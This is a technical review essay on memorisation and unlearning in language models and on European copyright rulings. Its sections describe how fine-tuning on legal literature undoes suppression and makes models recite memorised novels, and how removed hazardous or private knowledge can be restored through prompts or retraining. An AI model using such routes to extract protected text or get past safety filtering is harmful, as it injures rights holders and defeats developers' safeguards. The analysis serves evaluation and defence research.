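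The main results use $k = 5$, which is a low bar because a model can produce a five-word phrase like "at the end of the" without having read any particular book. The measure also pools a hundred attempts at each excerpt. A reader who didn't own the book couldn't assemble it from these outputs, because he couldn't tell which words of which attempt were right. Coverage therefore measures how much of the text the model can produce in pieces, when the real book is available to check them against.

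Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36 percent, and no single output reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Running all the books through the other two models would have cost too much, but preliminary tests gave similar results. GPT-4o responded to the summaries with passages that followed the plot in its own overwrought style, rather than refusing. In its version of *Coraline*, for example, the old house "wears its history like a cloak".

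Average coverage across the three models rose to 35.24 percent for books tested after fine-tuning on the same author's other works, and to 48.54 percent for books tested after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. The difference probably reflects the fame of the books tested rather than the fine-tuning text. The two groups contain different books, and the Murakami group includes *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *The Da Vinci Code*. Coverage rises strongly with the number of ratings a book has on Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70).

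### Short and long matches

The headline figure is that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. That is coverage at five words, for the books that did best. In the runs with Murakami, 76.6 percent of the covered words lay in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6 percent lay in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives a rough picture of an average book:

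| Length of the matching run | Share of the book, tuned on the same author | Share of the book, tuned on Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| 10 to 19 words | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 50 words or more | 0.6% | 2.7% |

In a novel of 100,000 words, 2.7 percent is about 2,700 words, or perhaps nine printed pages. Publishers would still object to that much, but it is far less than 85 percent of the book, which would be about 85,000 words.

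Some of the short matches are also chance. Liu and colleagues found that two unrelated books covered each other by only 0.90 percent on average, but a fine-tuned model's outputs for one book covered a different book by an average of 11.10 percent. This is higher than the 7.36 percent that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, so that baseline is not evidence of memorisation. The paper's multiples, such as the sevenfold increase "from 7 to 49 percent", also look too impressive, because about 11 of the 49 points are what a model fluently imitating fiction would score against a book it wasn't trained on.

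The real chance level may be higher still. A passage written from a summary of the right scene has the right characters and events in the right order, so it will match more of the author's phrases than a passage about another author's characters. Novels published after the models were trained would be a better control, because the summaries would supply the plots but the models could not have memorized the wording.

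None of this explains the long runs. A 50-word match with a novel doesn't happen by accident, and for a few books such runs make up much of the text. With GPT-4o, they cover 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. With Gemini, they cover 41.6 percent of *Sapiens*. After training on Joan Didion's other books, DeepSeek produced more than 400 words of her essay on self-respect in a single run. The longest run in the study exceeded 460 words.

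Results for less famous books vary a lot. GPT-4o's coverage of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* was 60.8 percent, with 117 runs of more than 20 words, the longest of them 225 words. Its coverage of Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach* was 19.6 percent, with two such runs, the longer of them 33 words. Ishiguro has a strong case that the model contains his novel, while McEwan could point only to a couple of sentences and a coverage score not far above chance.

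### Where the text came from

The summaries identified the scene for the model to write, but a summary closer to the original hardly helped it to copy more. The summaries were detailed and kept the names and the order of events, so they might have contained enough of the original wording for a model to rebuild the rest. Liu and colleagues used four measures of how closely each summary resembled its excerpt, and compared these with the longest run of copied text the model produced. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, every correlation was below 0.09.

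The choice of Murakami didn't matter much either. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave very similar results, as did training on Virginia Woolf, whose novels are in the public domain. When the researchers used machine-written stories instead, coverage barely rose and long runs almost vanished. They conclude that fine-tuning brings back memorised books only when the fine-tuning text was in the model's original training data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly were.

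This may be right, but the machine-written stories, which came from a collection called SimpleStories, are also simpler than Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model having seen the text before. Perhaps any good literary prose would work, because it moves the model from an assistant's way of writing to a novelist's. Testing new literary fiction that no model has seen would separate the two explanations. Both conditions were also tested on only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Under either explanation, a customer of a company that sells fine-tuning can set off the copying with books that are legal to use.

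Llama-3.1-405B provides the most direct test of the wrapper account, because its developer, Meta, published the weights both before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage:

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage at five words |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0%, with stretches of up to 2,680 words |
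| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Instruction tuning reduced the model's reproduction of the text to between one and about two times the chance level. Fine-tuning on Murakami's work brought most of the text back. It also brought back most of the text of two French novels, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

The books were already in the weights, but copyright training may not have been what kept the model from reproducing them. GPT-4o responded to the summaries in its own words when it could have refused. Training a model to write like an assistant would make it less likely to reproduce a memorised novel, even without copyright training, and this effect would disappear once someone trained the model to write like a novelist. If style accounts for much of the effect, a developer can't judge its copyright training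 by how rarely its chatbot quotes books.

Many long copied runs came from a different part of the book than the one in the summary: 39.9 percent of the runs over 20 words for GPT-4o, 21.1 percent for Gemini and 14.3 percent for DeepSeek. These passages tended to resemble the requested scene in meaning. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different summaries. A novelist who fine-tunes a model on her own work, with no wish to copy anyone, could therefore receive a paragraph of somebody else's book and not recognise it. Unlearning also becomes harder to check, because a method that stops one summary from producing a passage may not stop the others.

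Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned from complete pirated copies. Of the 81 books, 80 appear in the pirated collections Books3 or Library Genesis. The researchers also searched for the extracted passages in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words were missing, but only about 13 percent were missing when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. So most of even the longest passages are on the open web, in quotations or copies of the book. A developer who removed every pirated file might still train a model that can recite parts of *Twilight*, much as CommonCanvas could still draw Mickey Mouse.

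These results provide little evidence about Claim A, that content in the weights cannot be removed afterwards without wider damage, because nobody had tried to remove these books. The experiments show that ordinary safety and instruction training suppresses the books, and that fine-tuning which any paying customer could plausibly order undoes the suppression. They also provide a more demanding test for removal methods than most unlearning tests, because the model would have to remain unable to reproduce the books after training on unrelated literature, even with a hundred attempts per passage.

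### Blocking the exact words

A publisher might accept a model that still knows what happens in *Harry Potter* but can't recite the text. US copyright doesn't cover a plot, so this would satisfy most of the publisher's complaint without removing the book from the model entirely. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a method designed at Microsoft to block recitation while keeping that knowledge.

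The method picks one token after every five in the protected text. At each chosen position, it takes the model's ten most probable tokens, removes the most probable one, and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one. Suppose a model continues a clause in the dental supplier's contract with "41" at a probability of 0.90, "40" at 0.06 and "42" at 0.04. Removing "41" gives new targets of 0.60 for "40" and 0.40 for "42". Training then moves the model's probabilities towards these targets at the chosen positions and keeps them close to their original values everywhere else.

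The unlearning methods in the previous section share Obliviate's two goals, but gradient ascent lowers the true word's probability without limit, while Obliviate gives the model a sensible alternative. When Russinovich and Salem left out the second goal, the model stopped working properly. Obliviate skips any token to which the model gives a probability of 100 percent, because then there is no reasonable second choice.

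The Obliviate paper tests its method on four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was first trained on ten invented articles of about 380 words until it could recite nearly all of an article from a short opening. After Obliviate was applied, the longest passage shared by the output and the article fell from more than 360 words to 4 or 5. For passages from *Harry Potter*, *Moby Dick* and eight other books that the models had learned in ordinary training, it fell to between 2 and 5 words. Given the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, one model got as far as the Dursleys being proud, then continued with a different story about a son called Donald and a hedge.

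Russinovich and Salem report that performance fell by less than 1 percent on all four standard tests, but in their own results Qwen-2.5-7B lost about 2 points both times on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Other scores barely changed, and some rose. The damage became obvious only when they altered every token, which lowered the score on a test of truthfulness by 7 percent and made the model tend to repeat words.

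They also attacked the result with a program that searched for the shortest input that would make the model print a given sentence. After Obliviate, the first five sentences of *Harry Potter* needed about as long an input as reworded versions that the model had never seen. This is decent evidence that clever prompts alone won't easily bring back the exact wording.

Russinovich and Salem did not test the method against later fine-tuning. They designed it to prevent accidental copying in normal use, and they concede that a determined person could still extract information with a series of yes-or-no questions. That matters little for a novel, but the method would have been useless to the dental supplier, which worries about questions like "Does Harlow pay more than 40 dollars?"

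There is reason to doubt that Obliviate would survive fine-tuning. It changes about one token in six and keeps the model's predictions for the other five. Somebody who fed in the true text and looked at the token probabilities would probably find a long series of confident, correct predictions with a word missing at regular intervals. That looks much like a wrapper, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a little training could remove it. But they studied small models on simple tasks, and Obliviate alters specific word choices all through a text, which might be harder to reverse than a general habit of refusing. A small experiment could test this. A researcher could apply Obliviate to a few chapters, fine-tune the model on Virginia Woolf, and count the long runs of the original text that it reproduces.

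### What the courts decided

In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google made a similar statement. Whether this is true matters more in some legal systems than in others, because a court can consider what a model outputs or what it contains.

American judges have so far looked mostly at outputs. In two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, they accepted training on books as fair use. Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a professor of copyright law, point out that the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books was an important factor. They argue that a developer whose safeguards fail after simple fine-tuning may have a weaker defence. They may be right, but their own method is a poor substitute for buying a novel because it requires detailed summaries made from the novel. In the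 European Union too, outputs can be enough for liability. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Under rules like these, suppressing copyrighted text helps a company as long as the suppression works.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled, a week apart, on whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. The Munich Regional Court decided for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. It held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs and that this alone was copying, whatever a user later asked for. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and the court considered them too long and complex for the match to be chance. On this view, a model's refusal to output the lyrics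 is no defence, because the copy remains in the weights until it is removed.

OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, according to *GEMA gewinnt gegen Suno* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. By then the same Munich court had also ruled largely in GEMA's favor against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in a case about six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". That judgment isn't final either. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reports that one of the main questions was again whether the AI stores the songs.

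The English High Court seems to have reached the opposite conclusion on 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain or reproduce the work, and that Stable Diffusion does not.

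The two courts disagreed less than their rulings suggest, because they had different facts. In Munich, the model had reproduced the lyrics. In London, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes, both sides agreed that the weights of Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's images, so the judge never had to decide whether a model can hold a copy in scattered form. Liu and colleagues think evidence like theirs could have led to a different result. That seems plausible for *Coraline*, but for *On Chesil Beach* a court would have to decide whether a model contains a novel when it can produce two long sentences and thousands of short phrases from it.

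In December 2025, the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal because the legal point was new, important and one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The law firm Burges Salmon says a key question is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model could infringe because of how its developer made it, and removing every trace of the pictures from its weights would then not protect the company.

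## Removed knowledge supplied again in the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues call it "ununlearning" when a user supplies knowledge in the prompt that a model has lost or never had. This works because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to do a task from a description in its context. They argue that unlearning, however well it works, can't on its own achieve what they call content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be incapable of something, such as helping with a weapon.

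### Tigers and zebras

The paper's example is a toy model with six basic pieces of knowledge, called "axioms": ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The model combines these into concepts, called "theorems". Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model keeps the simpler concepts needed to describe one, because it needs "cat" for questions about cats and "big" and "striped" for questions about zebras. A user can write in the prompt that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. The developer could stop this by removing "striped" too, but then the model would do badly on questions about zebras. Similarly, a developer can delete every document that mentions bombs from the training data, but a model that can help with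 chemistry homework still has much of the relevant knowledge, and a user can describe a bomb without naming it.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{X}$ the forbidden knowledge and $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues claim that

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}),$$

so the right prompt makes the unlearned model behave much like the original.

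Even exact unlearning doesn't stop a model from using removed knowledge that the prompt supplies again, because its guarantee covers only the weights. A model that never read about tigers in training can still follow a definition of one in the prompt.

The paper contains no experiments. It claims that a model can use forbidden knowledge when the user supplies all of it, and that a model can assemble that knowledge from permitted parts, given a hint. These claims need different evidence, but they are hard to tell apart in the tiger example because the whole definition is three words long. With a real weapon, a user who could write out the full definition would hardly need the model, while a user with only a hint would depend on how well the model reasons. Researchers therefore need to measure how well the "≈" holds for each model and subject. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't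 solve every task perfectly from a description. But models reason much better now than they did in 2024, so the second claim is probably more worrying than it was then.

The paper explicitly leaves out unlearning done for privacy. This makes sense for the first claim, because a customer who pastes Harlow's glove price into the chat already has the price. But the second claim does apply to private facts. If the dental supplier's model has lost the 41-dollar price but retains an invoice for 200 boxes totaling 8,200 dollars, anyone can divide to get the price per box.

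### Rebuilding a fact from its neighbours

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) measured how often a removed fact can still be deduced from facts the model retains. They invented 100 people, along with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about them, and fine-tuned four models on this data. In one example, the fact to remove is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the removed fact is easy to deduce.

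Their definition of success takes this into account. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $\Omega$ everything that follows from the remaining facts under 48 rules about families. A method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U).$$

For a single fact, this can mean removing more than ten others. Wu and colleagues scored each method on how many of these necessary facts it removed and how many of the remaining facts the model kept. None of the four methods reached 80 percent on both. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77 percent of the other facts once it had removed at least 80 percent of the necessary ones. The targets were family relationships, and most of the other facts lost were also family relationships. The model kept a larger share of facts about jobs and birthplaces.

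The result is a little unfair to the methods, which were given only the fact to forget and not the facts that support it. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to supply those supporting facts. Their method searches a model for chains of facts that lead to the target, then picks the set of facts that breaks every chain and in which the model has the least total confidence. To forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a model also has to forget that Arthur is the father of at least one of them. On models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, the method made the model forget the target much more thoroughly than removing the target alone, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. As the tiger example predicts, the model still loses facts that someone may have good reason to ask about, such as who Ron's father is. The method also breaks only the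 chains that its search finds.

### Models that never read the material

Ordinary unlearning may leave traces in the weights, so it is a poor way to test what a truly ignorant model can do with a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the pretraining data, removing unwanted documents before training started. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on certain hazardous topics in biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The lighter version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep some harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

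The models answered harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In one test, the model chooses among four answers. The other, called cloze, scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them. Guessing gives 25 percent on both. The table combines these results with scores from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the non-profit research group EleutherAI published one of the models. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

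| Model | Hazard proxy, multiple choice | Hazard proxy, cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Lighter filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Lighter filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the cloze test. They scored noticeably above chance on multiple choice, probably partly because the wording of the options gives hints. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full set of questions. Neither filter did much harm to general ability. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

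O'Brien and colleagues then supplied the material in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each that would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when both were given them. This comparison is stricter than the formula for ununlearning requires, because the formula compares the model that lacks the knowledge with an original that answers from memory alone.

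So the first claim holds, at least for easy reading tasks. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiments, compares the set-up to a search tool that always finds the right page and never a misleading one. The test provides little evidence about the second claim, because finding an answer in an abstract takes much less reasoning than working out a dangerous procedure from harmless chemistry. The post suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both memory and context. If so, missing knowledge might hurt performance more on harder tasks.

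O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the results without the model, so the model may add little. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could train a model that lacks knowledge of sensitive biology and connect it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted scientist is using it. This plan depends on ununlearning, in which a model uses missing knowledge once it is supplied in the prompt.

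Developers may be able to do more than filter the training data before release. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered data and interleaved gradient ascent on medical text throughout pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Active suppression can therefore resist retraining better than filtering alone, although Shumailov and colleagues reason that no unlearning method could beat a model that never saw the material. A model that learns slowly from fine-tuning may still be able to use medical text in its prompt, so the obvious next test would be to give it a medical abstract there.

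### When forgetting damages reading

The last two rows of the table involve circuit breaking, further training that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text at right angles to their old direction while holding its activations on harmless text in place. In the open-book test, filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to pick the right answer even with the abstract in the prompt. Filtering alone couldn't stop models from using the abstract, and Shumailov and colleagues would want a defence that does. However, training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model, and none of the defences withstood fine-tuning on relevant papers combined with an abstract in the prompt.

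Ordinary unlearning methods can do similar damage unintentionally. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) studied private or copyrighted material that is not dangerous and that a user may have every right to paste into a chat. They trained two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to answer TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. They then used each of six methods to make the models forget 5 percent of the data, and asked the forgotten questions twice, once alone and once with the answer in the prompt. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong, agreeing with a human on 97.5 percent of a sample of 120.

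All six methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. On the smaller model, the loss ranged from 15.5 to 100 percent. How the methods work explains much of this. RMU scrambles the activations for forgotten text even when that text appears in the prompt, and NPO's penalty on the right answer carries over to prompts that contain it. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted probabilities instead of penalising the old answer, caused the smallest loss on both models, but it also removed less of the targeted knowledge than most of the others.

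Peng and colleagues' remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the usual two:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta) + \lambda_c\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big).$$

$q$ is a forgotten question and $c$ is a passage that answers it. The KL divergence, averaged over the forgotten questions, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The new term penalises the model for answering differently from the original when the passage is in the prompt, while the first term can still suppress the answer when it isn't. The first number in each table cell is the share of correct answers after ordinary unlearning, and the second is the share with the new term.

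| Model and method | Without the passage (lower is better) | With the passage (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

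General ability barely changed. The repair is less complete when the passage is messy. On the smaller model, RMU's score rose from 0.01 to 0.61 when the answer was buried in a long, noisy paragraph, and reached only 0.35 when five contradictory statements accompanied the true one. Some of that shortfall may just reflect a small model's difficulty with confusing text.

The researchers also used PISTOL, a dataset of sales contracts between companies, which is close to the dental supplier's situation. After they used RMU to make the smaller model unlearn the contracts between one pair of companies, it answered 25 percent of questions correctly when the prompt included the relevant contract text. With the new term, it answered all of them correctly.

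### A side effect, or a start on selective disabling?

After unlearning with RMU, the smaller model couldn't repeat or use particular facts even when they were in its prompt, but it otherwise worked about as well as models treated with the other unlearning methods. This seems at first to contradict the pessimistic prediction.

The model seems to have lost the ability to handle text about certain people, along with the facts about them. When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, it often printed fragments of words over and over. Supplying a false fact about the same author would help test this explanation. If the model garbled that too, the failure would extend to the whole subject, not just the removed facts. A supplier that unlearned Harlow's price this way might find that its model could no longer handle a Harlow delivery address. The garbling also leaks information, because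 an observer can use it to identify the names the model was meant to forget. Shumailov and colleagues make a similar point about refusals, which can show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

The damage also appears to be suppression. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretrained facts that RMU had hidden, and a little harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking. A company that lets nobody fine-tune its model could still find circuit breaking somewhat useful on a topic like weapons, where it wants the model to be bad at using text in the prompt. For private or copyrighted material, this poor reading is just a defect, and the context-aware results show that a developer can get the forgetting without it. They don't show that the forgetting is any harder to undo. The new term trains the model on the protected passages again, and NPO's scores without the passage rose slightly,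 so someone should run Deeb and Roger's retraining test on these models too.

Garbage harms a legitimate user less than a plausible wrong answer does, because it is obvious. Peng and colleagues gave the smaller model a passage saying that the fictitious author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After NPO, the model answered that she grew up in Tokyo and added plausible remarks about Japanese geology. About a fifth of its answers were wrong when the prompt included a passage. A clerk who pastes in Harlow's new contract and asks for the glove price could get a wrong number, stated confidently, and would have no reason to suspect that the company had made the model forget the old one.

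## Models trained or edited to copy less

The RMU models in the previous section accidentally lost the ability to use certain text in their prompts. Other researchers have deliberately weakened models' ability to copy any text, to find out which other abilities depend on it. Their experiments are directly relevant to Claim B, that a model can't lose its ability to copy from its context and still read that context well.

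### Induction heads

Each layer of a language model runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own weights. An induction head continues a passage that has already appeared in the context. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, explain it with a text of the form "A, B, ..., A", after which the head makes B likely. If the dental supplier's prompt mentions "Harlow Dental" and the model has just written "Harlow" in its reply, an induction head makes "Dental" likely to come next.

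1. An early layer contains a previous-token head, which adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Dental" in the prompt therefore carries the information that "Harlow" came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the new "Harlow", the induction head looks for an earlier position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Dental".
3. The head raises the probability of the token at that position, so "Dental" probably comes next.

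Once the model has written "Dental", the same steps find whatever followed it the first time, and the model can reproduce a whole page this way. The meaning of the tokens plays no part, so researchers can test for the ability with random strings. To measure how closely a head fits this description, they give the model $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and compute

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}.$$

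Here $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the second copy of token $i$ to the token after the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1.

The ability to copy can appear abruptly during training. Lv and colleagues trained a 162-million-parameter model whose loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens. It remained poor at copying random strings until 10 billion tokens, then improved sharply at around 15 billion. An earlier paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), proposed that induction heads drive much of in-context learning, partly because the two seemed to emerge together in training. If so, a model that can't copy can't learn much from its prompt either, which would make Claim B true.

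### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by changing what a model learns to predict. They named their method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Ordinary training counts the loss at every token. Hapax masks the tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which means that it leaves their loss out. It masks position $j$ if the token there and the one before it have already occurred as a pair:

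$$\mathcal{M}=\{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i \text{ with } 1<i<j\,\}.$$

In "the cat sat. the cat ran", this rule masks only the second "cat", because "the cat" has occurred before. The second "the" and "ran" are not masked, because a full stop followed by "the" is a new pair, and so is "cat ran". The model still reads the masked "cat" as context but isn't trained to predict it.

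Hapax penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it. Its rule masks the loss at every position where repeating the earlier continuation would be right, so wherever the loss counts, that continuation is wrong. At "ran", for example, an induction head would raise the probability of "sat", the token that followed "cat" last time, and the loss would penalise the error.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax. The rule masked the 31.7 percent of tokens that simple copying could predict. To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and checked whether the model supplied the missing one.

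After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the Hapax model's accuracy on this test was about 86 percent below the ordinary model's (13.3 percent against 93.7). By the end of training, it was 66 percent below. Some copying therefore seems to have returned later in training, even though the loss discouraged it.

Şahin and colleagues trained a third model as a control for 5,000 steps, with the same number of masked tokens, chosen at random. It copied random strings with 93.5 percent accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model, so less training alone did not explain the reduced copying.

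A stricter version of the rule treated similar tokens as identical, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It masked 52.5 percent of the text and lowered copying by 89 percent, but it harmed other abilities more. Average accuracy on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt fell to 10.9 percent, about half the ordinary model's.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, but only one did in the Hapax model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model, six lowered the probability of the copied token, compared with two in the ordinary model. A tester who can see token probabilities might be able to exploit this by looking for tokens with suspiciously low probabilities, as Hu and colleagues did with unlearned postcodes. Nobody seems to have tried this on a Hapax model.

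### Learning from examples and quoting from documents

The Hapax model could still learn from its prompt. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from outside the prompt. Each prompt has five worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and then a new item, such as "Egypt". The table compares the results with those from some tasks in which the model must pick its answer out of the prompt.

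| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 tasks with answers from outside the prompt | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when copying an earlier answer can't help | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Name the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find the person mentioned in a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Answer a question about a supplied passage | 14.5% | 5.4% |

The table includes the second row because some of the tasks have very few possible answers. In one, the model has to name a musician's instrument and there are only four, so the right answer has often already appeared in the examples. A model can do fairly well by repeating any answer it finds there. When Şahin and colleagues removed the examples that had the same answer as the test question, the ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 23.9 percent to zero.

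This second comparison is biased in Hapax's favor, though. If the right answer is never among the examples, a model trained to avoid repetition has an advantage unrelated to understanding the task. When the task is to label a review as positive or negative and all the examples are negative, such a model can answer "positive" without using the review. The Hapax model's accuracy on this task rose from 17.4 to 36.8 percent once the right answer was missing from the examples. In a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the Hapax model's accuracy rose from 28.8 to 86.7 percent.

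Better evidence comes from four word tasks (past tenses, plurals, synonyms and antonyms) in which copying an earlier answer hardly ever helps. The Hapax model averaged 39.8 percent on these tasks and the ordinary model 30.3 percent, and removing the shared answers made almost no difference. So a model can learn a rule from examples and apply it to new words without being good at exact copying. This is evidence against the idea that all in-context learning depends on induction heads.

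Claim B also concerns reading, where the results are much worse. Among the extraction tasks on which the two models differed by a statistically significant amount, the Hapax model did worse on all but one. It also averaged 9.4 percent on three tasks that required reading a longer text and choosing a label or answer, compared with 39.2 percent for the ordinary model. Hapax therefore doesn't refute Claim B.

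Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the right answer is often a phrase from the document, and Hapax discourages repeating phrases. Even tasks answered with a label usually require repeating a label from the examples. Questions that require close reading but whose answers don't appear in the prompt would show whether the model had trouble understanding the document or only quoting it.

Hapax also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random masking. A loss of 2.67 corresponds to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens, and 3.76 to choosing among about 43. If the whole gap comes from the third of the text that copying can predict, the Hapax model gives the right token there about a thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model does. On tokens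 that copying can't predict, its loss was slightly lower than the ordinary model's in later tests. The damage is therefore concentrated in names, quotations, code and other text that repeats itself, and such text is too common for a company to ignore the damage.

Both sizes of model are very small by current standards and fail most of these tasks with either kind of training. A large model might learn to read documents without copying, or to copy despite the penalty.

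### Copying by another route

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to attack induction heads directly. They added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the training loss, so that the model would pay for attending to the usual place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pm}}=\lambda\,\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h).$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the score computed on random strings, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those strings but kept copying natural text. With the score computed on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random strings because it had learned to attend one position away from the usual one and read the same information there.

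Şahin and colleagues also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled and the scores of all heads rose. Models keep learning to copy as long as copying helps them predict the training text. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective but defeats the purpose behind it, so they decided to change the incentive to copy instead of the heads that do the copying.

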